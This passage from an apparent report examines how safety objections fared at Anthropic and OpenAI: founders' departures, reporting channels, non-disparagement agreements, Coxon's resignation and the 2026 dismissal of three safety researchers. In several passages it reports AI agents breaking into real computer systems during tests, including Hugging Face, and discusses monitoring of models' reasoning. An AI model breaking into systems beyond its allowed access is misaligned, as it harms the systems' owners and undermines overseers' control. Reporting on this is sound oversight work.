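Anthropic is usually said to have seven founders. Some press accounts put the number who left OpenAI as high as about fifteen, presumably because they include people who followed within months. That is between 6% and 13% of a staff of 120, but the group included the heads of both research and safety policy. The case closely fits Hirschman's worry that the people best able to voice complaints leave first.

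Such a departure could make it harder for the remaining objectors to find allies. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of the 120 employees would have backed a safety objection and that 15 of those 30 left. The share of sympathisers would fall from 25% to 14%, and someone who sounded out five colleagues would have a 54% chance of finding an ally, down from 76%. This rough calculation leaves out the loss of two vice presidents who could have taken the objection to Altman themselves. Some safety researchers did keep objecting at OpenAI, and several resigned in 2024.

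Leaving as a group also let the Anthropic founders keep their allies and make the decisions at their new company. An objector who resigns alone usually has to join another employer and accept its decisions.

Whether this served their aims depends on a disputed theory. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" in a reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full. By showing that a company can build powerful AI responsibly, Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for its competitors, and Amodei thinks this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. As an example of the results, he cites Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular.

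Critics reply that a second well-funded laboratory sped up the race that had worried the founders. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can know what would have happened if the group had stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic has also made it easier for unhappy OpenAI researchers to leave by giving them another place to work, which may mean fewer people at OpenAI are willing to argue.

### Growth and new channels

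The New York Times put Anthropic's headcount at 160 in July 2023. Olson reports roughly 2,000 in early 2026, more than twelve times as many. If every manager supervises eight people, as in the earlier calculation, that growth adds only about one layer of management. It has a bigger effect on how much time the chief executive can give each employee. Spending half an hour a year with each one would have taken Amodei 80 hours in 2023 and about 1,000 in 2026.

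Anthropic partly gets round this limit by letting employees argue in writing where everyone can see. AllMind's *‘Argue with Dario’* quotes Anthropic's head of growth as saying that the company encourages employees to challenge Amodei openly in "notebooks" on Slack, its internal messaging system. An objection posted there doesn't pass through managers, and it lets silent sympathisers find one another, as the hearts on Turner's post did at Google DeepMind. However, everyone can also see who objected. A head of growth also has good reason to make the culture sound appealing to outsiders, and the channel's existence doesn't show how often employees use it to oppose important decisions.

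The company has a more formal channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable, and the October 2024 version describes how staff can report a breach.

1. An employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy.
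2. If the report concerns that officer's own conduct, it can go to members of the board of directors instead.
3. The company investigates, corrects any breach it confirms and keeps a record of what it did.
4. The officer regularly tells the board about serious cases and overall trends.

In the policy, Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. The procedure is stronger than anything OceanGate had. But the first two Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders, so an ordinary report would have gone to one of the people most committed to the company's strategy.

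The procedure also covers only breaches of the current policy, which Anthropic can change. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complained that the third version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Changing the policy doesn't breach it, so an employee who thinks the change is a serious mistake can't report it under the procedure and would have to raise it some other way, perhaps in a notebook.

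Anthropic has also had to correct its rules for departing employees. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic made a similar promise about future agreements. Anyone who resigned in 2026 could therefore criticise Anthropic's safety record more freely than Liguori could criticise Google.

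### Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision he opposed, and it isn't clear what he had raised with managers. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, groups his resignation with others that carried the "same warning". That seems too strong, because Sharma's complaint was far more general. A company can't give a reasoned answer to an objection without knowing which decision it concerns.

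Jacob Coxon was much more specific when he resigned on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI and worked on the main stage of training new models. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. He thought OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also wrote that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

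Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He objected to the strategy itself, so the procedure for reporting breaches would not have helped him. It isn't clear whether he had argued against it in a notebook, or with a manager, before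 he resigned.

Coxon told Mills that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. Other reports describe an even shorter stay. Giving up a valuable stake adds to his credibility, but he had seen less of Anthropic than a colleague of several years, and he did not work on safety.

Owning shares may also help explain why long-serving employees are slower to speak. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, one hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $20 million. Employees who resign keep the shares they have already earned, but they still have a reason not to frighten investors.

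Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, though House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). In October, Coxon told the New York City Council that AI companies still had a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

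Anthropic sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities to the same hearing. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a bill before the council that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties when an AI company breaks the rules. Coxon would probably have received nothing under the bill, because he reported no violation.

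### How colleagues and the company replied

Two senior employees publicly agreed with Coxon within about a day, while still working for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Marks said that he was writing in a personal capacity and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

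| | View of the danger | View of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Coordinated limits, perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance within ten years that AI kills everyone | Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for AI far beyond human ability |
| Marks | AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can reliably align it | Companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors |
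| Amodei | Mostly agrees with Coxon | A slower pace, without halting training or technical progress |

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks, in contrast to OceanGate's treatment of Lochridge and Google's of Gebru. But Hubinger and Marks said the danger was real, as Anthropic itself does, and neither called on the company to stop. Their posts show that senior staff can speak frankly in public about the risk, though the posts are weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior employee who publicly attacked the company's strategy and wanted to stay.

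paddo calls the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private belief once they see others doing so. Asch's experiments with a single ally make this plausible. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the belief was hardly secret. Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI as well as the benefits, as Gonzales reports, and its statement to CBS emphasised the strength of its safeguards.

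Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk soon agreed. The only evidence that Coxon prompted this is the order of events. According to paddo, the essay opened with the prospect of self-improving AI and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. Both concerns predated Coxon's posts, as did a July open letter in which more than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The resignation may have affected the timing or the amount of attention, but nobody has shown that it changed Anthropic's position.

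### Does Anthropic question its own strategy?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about AI, and the company has recruited people who share the worry. One would expect such a company to listen when an employee says a model is dangerous. The same recruitment could make it bad at hearing the objection that it should not build frontier models at all. People who believe that are unlikely to apply, and those who come to believe it tend to resign.

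Decent evidence supports the first half of this argument. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew part of its account of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had said that the models seemed to think the systems were part of the exercise, but admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". It found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then searched about 481 million records of model activity for others. Outside scrutiny played a part, so this isn't purely a success for internal voice, but a company that ignored safety problems would probably not have searched for more.

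The evidence for the second half is more mixed. Coxon's account supports it, since the belief that no competitor would be as responsible can justify continuing the work however dangerous it becomes. Olson describes concern about safety as a kind of ideology at Anthropic, with Amodei as its "high priest". In the reply to Calvin, Amodei conceded several mistakes, including in what Anthropic had told Congress about its models' break-ins. But he attributed many of the other things criticised to a strategy the company had held for years, and did not reconsider whether that strategy was right.

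An outside assessment shows a similar split. Gonzales reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any company in its summer 2026 safety index, a C+ against OpenAI's C. Both companies got a D+ for their preparations against existential danger. One might have expected a gap there too if selecting for concern about AI had made Anthropic much better at preparing for such danger. But the index grades published policies and practices, so it can't measure what employees say to one another.

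On the other hand, the notebooks suggest that staff can at least raise the question with Amodei. Anthropic employees also signed the July letter to ask for a brake on the whole industry. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Amodei also answered Calvin at length and in detail, giving reasons for the strategy. An outsider's objection to the strategy therefore succeeded by the lenient standard of receiving a reasoned answer.

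Some people at OpenAI also agree about the danger. Its chief scientist responded to Coxon by calling for extreme caution, and two of its safety staff said that the laboratories should slow down, according to paddo. Competition might therefore explain the reluctance to stop just as well as selection does. A company whose staff had no particular worry about AI would also be reluctant to give up a product worth billions.

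Coser expected a close group to react fiercely when a member attacked its reason for existing. Anthropic's leaders reacted to Coxon with something nearer to sympathy, which counts against a simple picture of a group punishing heretics. But Coser's suspicion of safety valves may apply. If the chief executive agrees with most of an objection and the company goes on building, the objector has been heard but hasn't changed the outcome. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is unfair to a proposal for a slower pace, which could require a large sacrifice from Anthropic if it were carried out, but paddo is right that Coxon and Amodei disagreed about who should decide.

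Anthropic's size should help any employee who does oppose its strategy. If only 1% of 2,000 employees agreed with them, they would have 20 allies, more than the number of people who left OpenAI to found the company. But those allies would be hard to find, because someone who sounded out ten colleagues would have less than a 10% chance of meeting one. When Coxon resigned, he urged other researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", which asks people who have not left to use their voice. A clearer test of Anthropic's openness would be whether an employee could argue publicly that the company should stop building frontier models and still have a senior job there a year later.

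## OpenAI, 2023–2024: the board crisis and the safety resignations

OpenAI had about 120 employees when Anthropic's founders left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that it had 770 by November 2023, by which time ChatGPT had made it famous. A six-member board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly every employee signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within five days. Many of the researchers working on AI's long-term dangers left during 2024.

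### How the complaints reached the board

The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had first complained to Altman himself, telling him in a September 2022 document that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Helen Toner, then a director, recalled in an interview covered by Gizmodo (2024) that two executives went directly to the board in October 2023 with screenshots that they said showed Altman lying and manipulating people.

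Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent it as a disappearing email, and had not shown it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". The independent directors were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. On 16 November 2023, all three and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal. They had told only their lawyers in advance.

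The complaints therefore reached people who could act on them and who did what Sutskever wanted. Lochridge had no similar way to bypass Rush at OceanGate.

But part of the memo was second-hand. Murati supplied most of the screenshots, as well as a claim about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had needed an internal safety review. Sutskever did not check the claim with the lawyer it concerned, and testified that he later realised he had not known whether it was true. He passed on claims with more confidence than he had grounds for, unlike NASA's managers, who had weakened warnings.

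Accounts also conflict on whether the complaints were about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In its summary of the review, reproduced in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust and denied that concerns about product safety or the pace of development led to it. It added that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never published the full review. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

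Toner, however, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She offered no details or documents to support this, according to the blog post, and Altman says he very significantly disagrees with her recollection. The dispute seems to have been mainly about honesty, but that still matters for safety because directors who meet occasionally depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing.

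### The staff letter

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" and gave no examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, offered a job to any employee who wanted one.

In a letter published on Monday 20 November, staff told the directors that the board lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatened to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of them, and Murati's name came first.

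Altman returned late the next day. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat on it, and D'Angelo stayed. Fortune (2023) credited the outcome to the threat of a mass departure, which Microsoft's offer had made believable.

The letter was itself a form of dissent, and it succeeded far faster than the Google petition against Project Maven. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together for a single employer, and the company could not have replaced them. But they used that power to defeat an earlier objection, which a handful of senior people had raised in private.

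The directors had kept their plan secret so that Altman could not undermine it, which left them without allies among the staff. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Many employees sincerely wanted Altman back. In *Artificial* (2024), a podcast about OpenAI, the journalist Keach Hagey described him as a very inspiring leader whose staff believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. The board also made it easy to side with him, since employees who had seen no evidence against Altman had little reason to trust the people who dismissed him.

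But some people signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign, partly because the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Unlike the Chicago scientists in Daniels's poll, OpenAI's staff could only sign or not sign, and their names were attached.

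Even employees with no opinion of Altman also had a strong financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If current employees had supplied all of those shares, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. After Altman's dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or the price to drop. Once he was back, The Information reported that the sale was on track again.

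The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. Few employees wanted to work at Microsoft, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Wccftech reported that Microsoft's promise was only verbal and that one employee doubted the company would pay for lost equity.

Some employees also said they had felt pushed to sign the letter, and Toner said people were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". In overnight text messages before the letter became public, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board.

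Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures at one point on Monday, so up to about 250 people signed after most of their colleagues had. Pressure could have mattered most for these late signers, because a missing name was becoming conspicuous. The conformity experiments suggest that some of them would have signed even if nobody had threatened them.

The most plausible reading is that most employees sincerely preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse, and that money and pressure led nearly all the rest to sign. Because all three motives favoured signing, nobody can say how many people signed for each reason. Murati signed even though she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, which is a good reason not to treat the letter as a vote of confidence in him.

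### Who left in 2024, and why

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Aschenbrenner says it broke that promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Several other prominent people left that year, not all of them over safety.

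| Who left | Role | When (2024) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | May | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | May | Shared Leike's concerns and had others |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May | To work on safe AI at a new company |
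| John Schulman | Co-founder | August | To work on safe AI at Anthropic |
| Suchir Balaji | Researcher | August | Copyright, and chatbots' harm to society |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September | No safety reason |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October | Limits on publishing, and a wish for independence |
| Rosie Campbell | Member of AGI Readiness | End of year | OpenAI dissolved the team |

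Kokotajlo, Leike and Krueger clearly left because of safety objections. Sutskever and Schulman moved to other safety work, which may be an implicit criticism of OpenAI.

By his account, Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023, before resigning, that the company should "pivot to safety", and Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Agreement alone falls short of a reasoned answer because it doesn't explain why so little is changing.

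In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were "people sort of individually giving up". Ordinary turnover is an unlikely explanation, because if each of the 30 had independently had a 15% chance of leaving that way, the chance of losing 14 or more would have been less than one in 10,000. But departures are rarely independent, since people follow their managers and friends. The estimate comes from a critic who had left in April, and he could not speak for everyone's motives.

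Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage, who left on much better terms, similarly complained about restrictions on his research. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post, and that OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models. Brundage wrote that no leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

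OpenAI distributed Brundage's AGI Readiness team among other teams. Campbell testified that about half of the team's members left the company instead. She said OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work, though she also thought Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and, he says, later told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for taking a concern to the board, which Sutskever had also done a few months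 earlier.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, so their public statements or silence are a poor guide to what they thought.

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in a form of equity that they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. For many, this equity was worth more than their salary.
2. Employees who left received a document to sign. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI and to reveal that it forbade this.
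3. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned, after 60 days.
4. Those who signed still depended on OpenAI for the chance to sell. In at least two sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose his equity. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024 and then published key passages from hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, a claim critics found hard to believe. OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would.

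Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about whether the threat worked, because most people signed, and a company has no need to confiscate equity from those who do.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees to withdraw the terms. It released some of them from the ban on criticism, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" their agreements, which is a weaker promise. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, noticed that his release didn't allow him to mention that the ban had existed, so he had to ask for permission.

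Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the evaluator METR, signed one of the agreements but later said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought that confidentiality rules, the laboratories' informal power over researchers and a wish to appear neutral discouraged criticism more. Still, former employees became more outspoken once the terms no longer applied. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) covers a public appeal against the company's plan to become more fully for-profit.

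### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published a letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough for AI, because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. not to use non-disparagement agreements, or threats to vested equity, to suppress criticism about risks
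2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against anyone who discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and others. The reply contained no commitment to the four requests.

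The fourth was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later reveal what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues asked for her ethical concerns before launches, even though she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Both could be right about their own employer. Achiam's worry is serious for objectors, because people excluded from meetings can no longer notice the risk.

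Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The article acknowledges that confidentiality agreements may have prevented the group from saying more.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Just over six months earlier, 747 employees had signed their names to a demand for Altman's return. Far fewer people may have cared about whistleblowing, but those who did evidently thought being identified was riskier this time.

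### What growth changed

Comparing OpenAI with itself when it was smaller avoids some of the problems of comparing two companies, because Altman ran it at both sizes and its stated mission was the same.

| | 2020 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | About 120 | 770 in November 2023 |
| Safety-minded leavers | Up to about 15 | About 14, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| Leavers as a share of headcount | Up to 13% | About 2% |
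| Did objections reach the top? | Yes | Yes, both Altman and the board |
| Public explanation at the time | Very little | Several, some of them blunt |

Objections still reached the people in charge as OpenAI grew. Kokotajlo, who was not an executive, could put his case to Altman in person. Many of the objectors left in both periods. Their numbers were similar, but by 2024 they made up a much smaller share of the company.

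As OpenAI grew, newer employees came to make up most of the objectors' colleagues. At least 650 of the 770 employees in November 2023, or 84%, had joined since early 2020, and most of them had presumably never worked in the small research laboratory whose habits the safety staff wanted to protect. Growth also reduced the authority of early employees. Brundage's responsibilities shrank as OpenAI hired senior policy and economics staff, which is known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered". Another former employee said that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

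OpenAI had 770 employees, which put it in the size range where the 2020 workplace survey found the most misconduct and retaliation, though one case isn't enough to confirm the pattern.

Too much else changed at the same time to blame headcount alone. Murati said that OpenAI's main goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. Microsoft's investment followed, and by October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion. Competition had grown too. During the board crisis, Murati worried about losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. According to Meyer, staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch in 2024.

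The money probably weakened dissent more than the headcount did. A laboratory of 770 people funded by research grants would have had no share sale to rescue and no equity for managers to threaten. Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was small and still purely a non-profit, had also signed a promise not to criticise it, but he owned no equity that it could threaten to take away.

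## OpenAI, 2026: the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI kept rearranging its safety teams after the departures of 2024. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they did nothing outside their jobs, which for at least two of them included talking to people at other organisations.

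By then OpenAI probably employed several thousand people, compared with 770 during the board crisis. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they wrote after their dismissal, that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition on pacing AI development. If the headcount was between 4,000 and 8,000, that is about 5% to 10% of the staff. An employee who objected on safety grounds therefore had hundreds of potential allies, although signing a request to the government alongside employees of rival companies is much easier than opposing one's own managers.

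### Where an employee could take a concern

In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promises protection from retaliation. It also has an anonymous hotline. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety: the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors; the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior staff who review risk assessments; and the Mission Advisory Council.

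Judging by the 2020 workplace survey, most people raise a concern with a manager first, and in 2026 the managers in charge of safety at OpenAI kept changing. The table draws on The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

| When (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |
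| July | Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left |
| July | News broke that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and the safety teams moved under a research executive |
| End of July | OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times (OpenAI denies this) |
| By mid-August | Achiam had left, and so had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year |

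The July reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product.

Under the new arrangement, an objection seems likely to reach someone important sooner, but that person would also be responsible for finishing the model. Mulloy had the same conflict at NASA over the shuttle's boosters. NASA's technical authorities now report outside the projects they check, whereas OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the projects, though the directors' committee remained outside.

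The dispute over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, is partly about what counts as a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August, a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject.

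The same article raises the concern that no single team now has an overall view, but it also gives the opposite argument, that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold that the company calls critical, so someone could evidently still stop a model, regardless of the reporting lines.

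### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the same day that an investigation had confirmed the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and each described on X what OpenAI had told them. The table combines the letter with their posts, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

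| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
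| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, without specifying what he had said to METR or when. The head of safety also ran the department where he would normally have raised a safety concern.

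Balesni's work outside the company concerned monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing, mainly by reading its written reasoning. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to preserving it. The letter says that he did this in discussion with directors and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. The three also deny leaking information about a less monitorable design to The Information, which published an article about it on 1 September. They point out that the leak harmed their negotiations with other companies.

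In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to honour its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how employees may deal with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also wrote that the firings and the rumours about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

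OpenAI gave its fullest reply on 9 October, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo, dated two days earlier, in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

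The company accepted the researchers' advice but rejected their account of why they had lost their jobs. Its agreement carries some weight because it also said publicly that it was still committed to outside evaluators. But a promise to be clear about the rules falls short of publishing them, and Altman's agreement with Kokotajlo in 2023 led to little, according to Kokotajlo.

### Signal messages and a letter from Congress

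More detail emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's records with METR after the break-in. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

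Disappearing messages make both accounts harder to check. People who work in security often use them as a precaution because they leave less for a thief to steal. But they also destroy evidence that could have cleared the researchers, and a company investigating a leak would naturally find them suspicious. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

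On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it would not fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

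Casar's letter, citing The New York Times, also describes a more ordinary case of voice. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the warning reached people who could act on it, but the reason they gave for leaving things as they were was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to their earlier letter.

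### What remains unknown

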